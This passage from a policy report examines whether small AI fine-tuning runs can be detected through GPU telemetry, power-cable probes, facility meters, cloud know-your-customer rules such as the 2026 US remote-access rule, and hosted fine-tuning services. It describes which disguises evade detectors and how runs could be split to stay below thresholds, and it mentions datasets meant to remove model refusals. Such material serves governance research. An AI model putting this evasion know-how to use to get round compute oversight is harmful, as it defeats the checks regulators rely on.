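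Utilities typically record a site's electricity use as hourly or quarter-hourly totals. The server run would raise those totals by 0.003 percent for five hours, much less than ordinary changes in customer demand. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured chips that were serving users and found that the timing of requests affected power draw more than anything else they varied. Grid operators notice much larger events, such as the one in July 2024, when a transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load, as much as 150,000 eight-GPU servers draw, to disconnect almost at once.

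### Why training leaves a pattern

Running a model takes only a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass and a parameter update, so full fine-tuning takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, and LoRA about twice as much.

The extra arithmetic is not enough to identify training, because a power reading doesn't show how many tokens the chip processed. A chip doing three times the work per token looks much like one serving three times as many tokens. The timing of the work is a better clue.

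Wang and colleagues recorded power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs on four types of Nvidia data-center chip, using full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA. Each forward pass caused a short burst of high power, and the backward pass after it lasted longer, with power that varied more. After one or more of these pairs, the chips updated the parameters and the cycle began again. When the software occasionally saved a copy of the model, computing nearly stopped and power dropped sharply. Serving users also produces cycles, because the chips process prompts at high power and then generate answers at lower power, but steady serving had no regular drops this deep.

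The update is a short, low-power phase because the chip spends most of it moving numbers in and out of memory. LoRA makes it even shorter because the chip updates only the small set of added weights.

Another distinctive feature of runs on many chips is that the power draw of hundreds or thousands of chips rises and falls together, often about once a second. This happens because the chips usually have to exchange their corrections before each update, so they all compute and then all communicate.

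### Telemetry from the chip

Nvidia chips already report many readings about themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether nine of them are enough to recognize training: power draw, temperature, how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, processor clock speed, memory clock speed, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer.

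The researchers took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. In 867 of the runs the chips were training, in 352 they were running finished models, and in 185 they were doing other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The training runs included 152 that divided models of 7 to 70 billion parameters among several chips, and 42 that used LoRA. In another 421, the researchers disguised the training.

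A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote, then sorted the runs. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to 30 seconds of readings, such as whether the power rose and fell regularly. Rahman and Tajdari always tested the forest on runs it had not learned from. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and found 98.9 percent of the training. It also wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work, which would mean many false alarms at a large site.

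The program also worked on GPU models missing from its training data. When the researchers trained it on data from eight of the nine models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99 percent of the time, whichever model they left out. The nine included a laptop card of the same generation as the RTX 4090 used in the desktop run and two newer gaming cards, but not the RTX 4090 itself. A program trained on data from only one consumer card often got fewer than half of the data-center cases right, so variety in the training data mattered.

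Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise and retrained the program after each round. After retraining on a disguise, the program caught every run that used it. It caught an average of 92 percent of runs with disguises that were new to it. For training spread over several chips, that average was at least 99.6 percent, because the traffic between chips provided more evidence. On average, 6.2 percent of disguised runs on one chip escaped detection, excluding those with disguises designed with inside knowledge of the program. The weakest result was for LoRA runs with disguises designed with that knowledge, of which the program caught only 42.6 percent when the disguise was new to it.

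The server run's eight chips make it easier to detect, while its use of LoRA makes it harder. The published results don't include a disguised LoRA run on several chips, so they don't show which effect is larger. But most people who fine-tune a model have no reason to hide it, and the results for undisguised training suggest that the program would recognize their runs.

These results depend on honest readings. A cloud company can read the telemetry of its own machines, and a customer who doesn't control the underlying system can't easily change it. The company could therefore use a program like this one to recognize the server run and the cluster run. An inspector who checks on the cloud company itself has a harder job, because the company controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would be necessary in that case:

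- The chip has to pass its readings to the monitor by a route that the operator can't alter.
- It has to sign them with a secret key, so that nobody can substitute other readings or replay old ones.
- The computer has to verify the monitoring software when it starts.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that tamper-resistant readings of this kind don't exist yet. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs on servers that the operators control.

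The evidence has other limits. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once and tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020. Their accuracy figure pools all types of training, and LoRA made up only about 5 percent of the training runs. They also report no test on reinforcement learning. To recognize a run like the one on Kimi K3, a monitor would have to watch long enough to see the chips switch from generating answers to training.

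### A probe on the power cable

An inspector who doesn't trust the operator's software can measure the chip from outside. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version of this with a smart plug on a desktop computer. During ordinary work, changes in the chip's own power readings closely matched changes at the wall. Some of the disguised runs also made the rest of the computer draw much more power than usual, which the plug recorded but the chip's telemetry did not.

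Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a more precise instrument. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of running a model and 250 of other computing. They used 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The training used full fine-tuning, LoRA, or a method that combines several batches before each update, so all of it was the kind of work an adaptation run does.

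The program sorted 97 percent of the recordings correctly, including recordings of models that were new to it, while always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The quiet update phase was the clearest sign of training. Most of the useful information was in slow changes, so accuracy fell only to about 95 percent when the program used one reading in 256. A much cheaper instrument might therefore be good enough.

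They also made 680 recordings of training that they had disguised in four ways. For three of the disguises, the program caught at least 99 percent of the recordings, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. Disguised LoRA was again the hardest to detect, and the program caught between 48 and 88 percent of it. Adding a rule to detect the update phase raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, which would be very expensive for a company with thousands of chips. This hardly matters for a small run, since the server run would take 7 to 16 hours instead of 5.

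Gargiulo and Kulp chose settings so that each recording of ordinary training contained at least one complete update. With the batch size in the earlier offloading example, the server run would make an update only about every 46 seconds, so an inspector would need to record for a minute or more to be sure of capturing one. Their recordings of models in use covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers, which uses the chip quite differently.

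The method needs physical access to the servers, and Gargiulo and Kulp think regulators would probably have to monitor continuously on site. They used one probe to monitor one chip, so a site with 10,000 chips might need 10,000 probes unless one probe can cover several chips, which they did not test.

### Checking against a declaration

Inspectors can also check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, which doesn't require knowing what every kind of training looks like. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a current probe on one H200 and a model with 168 million parameters. The declared activities were reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Kimpson recorded the chip during each one and fitted a program to the recordings. The program then flagged anything that looked different.

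The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, although it had no examples of training to learn from. On the test day it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur while the chip is serving users. The test also did not include the type of disguised LoRA run that was hardest for the other detectors to catch.

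The check is only as reliable as the recordings of declared work. When the recordings came from a single day, the program flagged 29 percent of ordinary inference on other days. Incomplete or corrupted recordings could also make the program miss training without raising any alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the program with known training runs.

An alarm means only that the chip did something its operator hadn't declared. The program also flagged harmless computing unrelated to AI, and training that produced no new model because the software discarded the updates. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

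This approach suits a data center that runs a few known workloads. A cloud company that rents servers to the public doesn't know in advance what its customers will run. If it declared fine-tuning as permitted work, the server run could pass as declared.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings. One, which had learned from disguised training, flagged all of his prompt reading as training. The other, which had learned only from ordinary work, flagged just 2.4 percent of it but completely missed one of the hidden runs. Differences in equipment and model may explain part of the problem, but the results show that a classifier that works well in one laboratory won't necessarily work at another site.

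### One power meter for a whole site

A facility meter would be much less intrusive than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular rise and fall in power draw from chips working together. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then looks for a strong rhythm that continues from piece to piece, allowing for small changes in its frequency. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, which ordinary utility data doesn't provide.

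In simulations, the detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The researchers based the simulated training runs on published measurements of chips and data centers, but they devised their own model of a site serving users and haven't compared it with real recordings.

This test deliberately makes the small runs part of the background. In the simulated data center, one dominant job uses 90 percent of the computing power, four smaller training runs share 5 percent, and four fine-tuning runs share the other 5 percent. The detector is used to classify the dominant job as training or serving users, and the eight small runs are present in both cases. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold with these runs going on, so the detector does not respond to them.

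If the AI chips at a site drew 300 megawatts, each of the four fine-tuning runs would draw 3.75 megawatts, about twelve times as much as the cluster run and 375 times as much as the server run. A facility meter would therefore have almost no chance of singling out the cluster run or the server run.

A meter that covered less equipment might do better. In the simulations, the detector still found every training run when the run used only 20 percent of the AI power behind the meter. At that threshold, a meter could find the cluster run within a group of up to about 160 servers, and the server run within a group of about five. These estimates are optimistic because a small run's power draw may have a different or weaker rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues found that a single A100 drawing 370 watts varied by only a few watts over each training cycle, since one chip has no others to wait for. On a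 household meter, a refrigerator's load would hide such a small variation.

They also simulated operators who try to hide a large run. The most successful approach hid 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught 87 percent of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. In a small experiment, this approach needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model. That would be a large expense for a run that costs millions of dollars, but it would add only about $170 to the cost of the server run. The server run would also finish long before the detector had a full day of recordings.

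Other kinds of work can also set off the detector. The researchers simulated five workloads that don't train a model but have a similar rhythm, including a program unrelated to AI and a regular stream of user requests. Even detectors more elaborate than the one above classified each workload as training at least 97 percent of the time. Permitted fine-tuning would also set off an alarm if it used a large enough share of the power.

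A meter is even less reliable for measuring how much computing took place, because some operations use more energy than others, so the same electricity total fits many different amounts of work. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machines could do at full speed. Using measurements from A100 chips, they got 116 percent in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of operation faster than others. With the strictest extra checks, including repeating the declared work, it fell to 5.9 percent. If that figure also held for 10,000 H100s, the hidden work that could not be ruled out in one day would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for eight cluster runs or 1,200 server runs.

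### Training, fine-tuning and prohibited runs

An inspector might want to know whether a chip is training a model, whether that training is fine-tuning, and whether it breaks a rule. The studies mostly address the first question. The table shows what sensors could establish about each example run.

| | Desktop run | Server run | Cluster run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it training? | Probably, but only from readings at the computer itself | Probably, if the cloud company reads the chips' telemetry | Probably, from telemetry or from a meter covering a small part of the site |
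| Is it fine-tuning? | Only by indirect reasoning | Only by indirect reasoning | Only by indirect reasoning |
| Is it prohibited because of its size? | No | No | No, under current thresholds |
| Is it prohibited because of its purpose? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Although a run on a desktop computer is the easiest to classify in a laboratory, it is the hardest to monitor in practice. Rahman and Tajdari's program works on gaming cards, but they note that proposals for overseeing AI generally exclude consumer hardware, and the owner controls all of the software on the computer.

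None of the detectors separates fine-tuning from training a model from scratch. Rahman and Tajdari put both into one category, and Wang and colleagues use fine-tuning to represent all training because both repeat the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update. For models of the same size on the same chips, the arithmetic is identical whether training starts from random weights or downloaded ones. An especially short update phase may suggest LoRA, which people mostly use to adapt existing models.

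An inspector who also knows the model's size can tell from the hardware and the length of the run whether it is fine-tuning. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the server run from scratch would take the server's eight H100s about 80 years, so a five-hour run on that model has to be an adaptation. Memory use gives only a rough upper limit on the model's size, because a small model can also fill a chip's memory if the chip processes many examples at once. The same readings could therefore come from a student training a small model from scratch.

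Sensors can help enforce a limit on the amount of compute. Eight H100s working at their theoretical peak for five hours would perform 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/700 of a 10^23 FLOP limit. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the running time could therefore be sure that the run was below the limit, whatever it was doing.

Whether a run breaks a rule about purpose depends on what is in the training data. Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their readings reveal nothing about the data, the model's weights or its settings, since cloud customers want to keep these private. Gargiulo and Kulp, however, cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's weights or reconstruct users' text. If inspectors could read training data in a similar way, they might recognize a dataset meant to remove a model's refusals, but they could also read private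 data such as a hospital's discharge notes.

For rented machines, a telemetry alarm would at least tell the cloud company which customer to ask.

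## Would cloud know-your-customer rules notice a small run?

A cloud company that rents out GPUs knows who pays for them and how many chips each customer uses, hour by hour, but it usually knows very little about what the chips are doing. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks therefore help much more with rules about who may use the chips than with rules about what the chips are used for.

### What a provider sees when it rents out GPUs

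A customer who rents bare GPUs gets all or part of a machine and controls the software on it. The provider supplies power, cooling and a network connection. It keeps a record of the account name, email address, payment details, login IP addresses, and the chips and hours billed. It can also measure how much data goes in and out.

A provider could get some clues from data volume. For the server run, the customer would download about 140 GB of model weights. The training data would be easy to overlook, because 100 million tokens at roughly four characters each take up about 400 MB, and the finished LoRA add-on is about the same size. But a customer who wants to run a chatbot on the same model also downloads 140 GB, and encryption hides the contents in both cases. If the provider keeps its own copies of popular models, as some do, even the download may not show up in its internet traffic.

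The provider could often look further, because it controls the software underneath a customer's virtual machine. Google, for example, sells a service that scans the memory of its customers' machines for signs of cryptocurrency mining. But cloud companies don't normally inspect customers' code, data or models, because contracts and privacy laws limit this and customers would object. Customers can also block inspection with "confidential computing", a feature of the H100 and later Nvidia chips that encrypts the customer's work so that the owner of the machine can't read it.

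The type of rental also affects how much telemetry the provider gets. If the customer controls the GPU directly, the software that reports GPU utilization runs on the customer's side. The provider may then have only power and temperature readings from the server's management hardware, fewer than the nine readings Rahman and Tajdari's detector used.

### Cloud companies as checkpoints

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue for using cloud companies in oversight. They propose four roles for providers: securing the systems they host, keeping records for governments, verifying what customers do, and acting against customers who break the rules. They also argue that, without reading anything confidential, providers can estimate how much compute a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference.

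Knowing how much compute a customer uses and whether it is probably training a model is enough to enforce a compute threshold. If a customer uses 20,000 chips for three months, the provider can tell that it is probably training a frontier model and can ask whether it has met its legal duties. For the server run, the provider would see 39 GPU-hours of probable training, which also describes a student project. Record keeping still works at that size, because the provider has a customer name for a $180 bill just as it does for a $50 million one.

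### The US remote-access rule

The US has used know-your-customer (KYC) rules mainly to keep Chinese companies from getting large amounts of compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the agency is still collecting comments.

The rule regulates chips and the companies that sell or hold them. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies are headquartered in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these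 places, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects a supplier to obtain the data center's own KYC checks and be able to produce them. According to the requirement quoted in National Law Review, these checks must cover whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control "any data center customers." If a data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

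The duty continues after delivery. If a data center in Japan buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats this as a new transfer that needs a license, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centers that already provided this much compute to such companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

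BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the only link is digital. A provider therefore can't avoid the threshold by putting 400 H100s in each of two buildings and running them as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would combine their capacity, and whether to separate the compute they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

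A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, provided the exporter reports each month on the parties, the chips and the quantities. These reports help BIS track where chips go, but they don't list who later rents them.

### Work done for someone else

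Instead of renting chips itself, a Chinese company could pay a company in another country to train a model for it. BIS anticipated this, so the 12 million TPP includes access by an outside customer that trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also reads the rule as covering models trained on rented chips and then supplied to these companies.

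Suppose a Malaysian contractor rents 800 H100s to adapt an open-weight model for a Chinese bank. The data center has a Malaysian customer, Malaysian payment details and ordinary chip use. It can learn about the bank only by investigating the contractor's business or being told by the contractor or someone else. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that data centers ask customers to state what they will use the compute for, including any model training, and write bans on prohibited uses and resale into their contracts. This is sensible advice, but an intermediary hiding its client can sign such a statement too.

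The exemption for recommender systems also depends on what the customer declares. No license is needed if the compute is only for a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products or content. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute is involved and what checks the supplier made. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content don't qualify.

A Chinese retailer could thus rent 1,000 H100s to train a recommender, but its supplier would need a license if the retailer used the same chips to fine-tune a chatbot. Both are training, and they could not be reliably told apart from the power readings in the last section. Katten also notes a contradiction that BIS should clear up. The rule's introduction seems to give operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a license, but the exemption has no such limit.

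### How far the example runs fall below the threshold

Exceeding 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers, by National Law Review's count. With newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

The server run's eight H100s come to about 127,000 TPP, or 1 percent of the threshold. The cluster run's 256 come to about 4.05 million, or 34 percent. The desktop run uses the owner's card, so it involves no cloud provider.

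The threshold limits how much capacity customers have at one time, regardless of what they use it for or how long they keep it. If 750 H100s run for 30 days at 30 percent of their peak speed, they perform 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 40 percent about 7.7 × 10^23. Even the lower figure is enough for 96 cluster runs or nearly 14,000 server runs. A company could rent 757 H100s for a year, for about $30 million at the on-demand price, and perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP without exceeding the threshold. That is more than the estimated 6 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the server run's base model from scratch.

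BIS aimed the rule at amounts of compute suitable for training or running advanced models, so missing small runs is not a failure of the rule. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let each customer receive more than twice that amount without a license.

A smaller run could still fall under the rule, depending on whose access BIS adds together. WilmerHale describes the total as the combined access of all companies covered by the rule at a data center. On that reading, three Chinese companies that each rented 256 H100s from the same provider would together exceed the threshold, with 768 chips. Katten describes the threshold as applying to a single company and advises tracking compute for each group of related customers. A provider that follows Katten's advice could miss the combined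 total.

The other is an older control from 2023, which BIS now interprets as applying if a covered company is a data center's "primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of its total compute. There seems to be no minimum size. A Chinese company that rented 256 of a small operator's 400 H100s would have 64 percent of the operator's compute. But the cluster run lasts only 22 hours and would use about 0.2 percent of the operator's annual capacity. The outcome would depend on the period BIS looks at, and a supplier could hardly know about a one-day rental when it shipped the chips.

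If a Chinese-owned company does a run on one rented server, the most likely trace is an entry in a customer list. BIS expects data centers to check the ownership of any customer, so a company that rents one server for an afternoon should be on the list with its owners. The entry would show who rented eight H100s and for how long.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS said in an advisory opinion in January 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, only results from chips that stay where they are.

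BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the agency's powers to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill had not passed when BIS issued the rule, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the agency has the authority for everything in the rule.

BIS presents the new license requirement as a logical extension of existing controls on shipping chips. Its case looks strongest for chips the supplier has not yet shipped, since export law has long restricted shipments based on what the buyer will do with the goods. It is harder to see why a change of user counts as a "transfer" when the chip stays in the data center's rack. BIS also claims that some past rentals to Chinese companies violated the 2023 control. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about earlier arrangements "significant but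 contestable".

A court decision against BIS would make little difference to small runs under the current threshold, but it would matter a good deal for any later attempt to lower the threshold, because that attempt would rely on the same authority.

### Data centers in the United States

The November rule covers only chips that leave the country. As National Law Review points out, chips in a US data center have not been exported, so the rule does not apply to a Chinese company that rents them remotely.

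In January 2024, the Commerce Department separately proposed that US cloud companies identify every foreign customer, whatever the size of the order. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, verified customers' identities, and required foreign resellers of their services to do the same. They would also have reported foreign customers' training runs if the resulting model could help with serious cyberattacks.

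President Biden's 2023 executive order set the initial threshold for such reports at 10^26 operations, on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, almost 400 times as many as the cluster run uses. So the proposal would have put the names of foreign users doing server runs on file, but nobody would have had to report the runs.

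The proposal appears never to have taken effect. The Commerce Department had not issued a final version by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order that the reporting duty was based on. The identification duty was based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could have gone ahead with that part. The November 2026 rule doesn't revive it.

Sanctions law bars US cloud companies from doing business with listed people and organizations, no matter how little compute they want. A provider that screens its customers properly could turn away a listed organization that wants a single server for five hours. This is probably the most useful thing KYC can do about small runs, but it works only against customers who are already on a list and give their real names.

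### Small providers and GPU marketplaces

Proposals to have cloud companies screen their customers assume that only a few companies can supply the compute, which is true for frontier training. But eight GPUs are much easier to find. Many smaller companies have a few hundred or a few thousand chips to rent, and a customer can often start within minutes with an email address and a payment card. Some of these companies accept cryptocurrency.

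Marketplaces such as Vast.ai split the provider's knowledge between the site and the machine's owner. The owner, who may be a company or a hobbyist with a few gaming cards, lists the machine on the site, and customers rent it by the hour. The site knows the renter's account and payment. The owner can see that the machine is busy and how much data is moving, but may know nothing about the renter. To link a renter to the machine's power readings, the site and the owner would have to share records, and the owner of a gaming card in another country has little reason to keep any.

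These sites also let people who don't own a suitable card rent one for the desktop run. Any identity check that takes a staff member more than a few seconds would cost more than the 40-cent rental.

Such a marketplace probably wouldn't count as a set of linked data centers under the November rule. Its machines appear on one website, but if each rental is separate, they don't balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A large marketplace could then give many customers from listed countries access to small amounts of compute without anyone having to add up the total.

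### Rules in other countries

Malaysia, which has many of the data centers that rent to Chinese companies, plans a different kind of disclosure. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Import figures would help investigators compare the chips that entered the country with the chips installed, which is the comparison in dispute at Megaspeed. They would not show who rents the chips, and the server run would be hidden among everyone else's work in the power figures.

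China has stricter identity rules. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to verify users' identities for many services, and large Chinese cloud companies ask customers to register under their real names. If a Chinese team rented domestic chips for a server run, the provider would therefore have a record of its identity, but foreign inspectors would have no right to see it.

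### What a lower threshold would catch and cost

A government could lower the threshold and apply it to all customers, wherever they come from. The table shows how many H100s a customer would need to exceed various thresholds, and which example runs each threshold would cover. The last column is the largest number of customers that could be above the threshold at the same time in a data center with 10,000 H100s, which gives a rough idea of how many checks a provider would have to do.

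| Threshold (TPP) | H100s needed to exceed it | Runs covered | Most customers above it at once, per 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.9 million (AI Diffusion Rule allowance) | 1,700 | None | 5 |
| 12 million (November 2026 rule) | 758 | None | 13 |
| 4 million | 253 | Cluster run | 39 |
| 100,000 | 7 | Cluster and server runs | 1,428 |
| 5,000 | 1 | All three, if the desktop run used a rented RTX 4090 | 10,000 |

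A threshold of 4 million TPP looks manageable. A provider of this size would have at most 39 customers above it at any moment, each spending more than $27,000 a day at the on-demand price. An ownership check that cost the provider $50 in staff time would equal 0.2 percent of the cluster run's $25,000 rental bill.

The customer could easily stay below the capacity threshold, because it doesn't depend on how long a job runs. The same job could run for three and a half days on 64 H100s, which total about 1 million TPP. With LoRA and 4-bit weights, one server with eight B200s could hold the model and might finish in about 12 days. That server has a TPP of about 288,000, or 2.4 percent of the current threshold. Splitting the cluster run into shorter sessions with different providers would make it even harder to detect.

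A threshold on total chip-hours would catch the slower version of the run. Providers could, for example, check any customer who used more than 1,000 H100-hours in a month. This would cover the cluster run's 5,600 hours even if it ran more slowly, but not a single-server run, which uses 39. A customer could still split the hours among six providers or six accounts, so the rule would need a shared register of customers. Whoever ran the register would have a list of what every AI company was renting, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would want.

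At 100,000 TPP, nearly everyone who rents a full server would need a check. With five-hour rentals, the 1,250 eight-GPU servers in a data center of this size could have 6,000 customers a day. A $50 check would add 28 percent to the price of a server run, although a provider could spread that cost over a repeat customer's runs. The heavier burden would fall on people who can't easily prove who they are or who owns their company, including new companies and researchers in countries with poor business registers.

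In return, the government would get a name for each run. A name is useful after something has gone wrong, if investigators can trace a harmful model back to a particular provider. An identity check gives no warning beforehand, because it doesn't show what a customer plans to do. Someone who didn't want to give their name could buy four used RTX 3090s and do the server run at home in about three days.

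## What do hosted fine-tuning services see?

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends a job to a provider that already has the model, instead of renting a GPU server and doing the training themselves. The customer supplies training examples or, for reinforcement learning, a set of tasks and a way to score the answers. The provider runs the training on its own machines, stores the adapted model and usually runs it for the customer afterward.

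A company that rents out bare GPUs sees payments, hours and data volume, but a hosted service handles the training data itself. It could therefore tell a hospital's discharge notes from a dataset meant to remove a model's refusals, a difference that chip records and power meters don't show. It also knows the model's size and the number of tokens, so it can calculate a run's FLOP directly. This applies to both the desktop run and the cluster run.

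### Services available in December 2026

OpenAI is shutting down its fine-tuning service, the best known for closed models (models whose developers don't publish the weights). On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it stopped accepting new jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models, which is scheduled for January 14, 2027, for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions.

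Large cloud platforms also fine-tune closed models, as Microsoft does for OpenAI models on Azure. Tessl, a software company, wrote after OpenAI's May announcement that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini on Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock. The claim is one sentence on a company blog, so it is weak evidence that both services are still open.

A third kind of service lets customers direct the training of open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the main example, Tinker. The customer writes a training program that runs on their own computer and calls four functions on Tinker's servers. One function makes the model write text, another calculates corrections to the weights from a batch of examples, a third applies those corrections, and a fourth saves a copy of the weights. The company says customers keep control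 of the data and the program, but the data still passes through Tinker's machines because Tinker needs the examples to calculate the corrections.

Thinking Machines Lab ended the waiting list for Tinker in December 2025 and opened it to anyone (*Tinker*). The service was still operating in November 2026. Its models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, which covers the sizes in all three example runs. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a demonstration in which one of the company's own models fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The company's model wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared several training methods and corrected its own mistakes in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. The company says the fine-tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15 percent lower than the original's.

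| | Closed model, tuned by its developer | Closed model, tuned on a cloud platform | Open model, tuned on Tinker | Any model, on a rented GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider receive the training examples? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in batches | Not in readable form, normally |
| Does it receive the scoring rules for reinforcement learning? | Yes | Yes, if it offers this training | No, only the scores | No |
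| Does it usually run the adapted model? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Can the customer take the adapted model away? | No | No | Usually | Yes |

### Checking who the customer is

Tinker's identity checks rely heavily on what customers declare. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, updated in January 2026, requires accurate account and payment information and forbids customers to hide their identity. Customers also confirm that they aren't on US, EU or UK sanctions lists, that no listed party controls them or owns half of them, and that they aren't in a country under comprehensive trade restrictions. The last condition seems aimed at countries such as Iran and North Korea and would not, by itself, exclude an ordinary Chinese company. The terms don't commit Thinking Machines Lab to verifying any of these statements.

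As a side effect, OpenAI's shutdown has limited fine-tuning to organizations with a history on the platform, so someone opening an account under a false name today could not start a job there.

The companies that supply hardware to a hosted service also can't see who its customers are. Thinking Machines runs some or all of Tinker on other companies' infrastructure. A data center that followed the November 2026 export rule and checked its customers' identities would identify Thinking Machines, but not Thinking Machines' own customers. Power readings would not separate those customers either, because with LoRA a service can load one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model and train many customers' small add-ons on the same chips. A sensor might show that the chips were training, but only the service's records would show how many runs there were and whose they were.

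Those records would also link a project's failed attempts, because a hosted service has every attempt under one account, unless the customer uses several.

### Screening the training data

A provider can check a customer's data before training on it. A March 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation describes software that scans the file when the customer uploads it. If the software finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer isn't charged and gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft may have changed the details since then.

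Automatic screening of this kind takes little compute for most runs. Screening a token requires only a forward pass, which uses a third of the compute of training on it. An 8-billion-parameter model would use 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP to process the server run's 100 million tokens once, about 4 percent of the run's own compute. For the desktop run the figure would be 33 percent, because the screening model would be as large as the one being trained. A smaller screening model would use less compute, and data repeated over several epochs needs screening only once.

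Tinker makes it harder to screen training data in advance because the examples arrive in batches during training. To judge the dataset as a whole, a provider would have to collect the batches as they came in.

Screening can also block legitimate customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer whose files OpenAI had rejected as unsafe insisted that they were clean and complied with its policies. Another complained that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after the customer had prepared it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the files, but such blocks give legitimate customers a reason to go elsewhere.

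Training data that looks harmless can still weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, reported this from a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Screening examples one by one will therefore miss some of these cases, even with better filters, and researchers have tested what a more thorough check could add.

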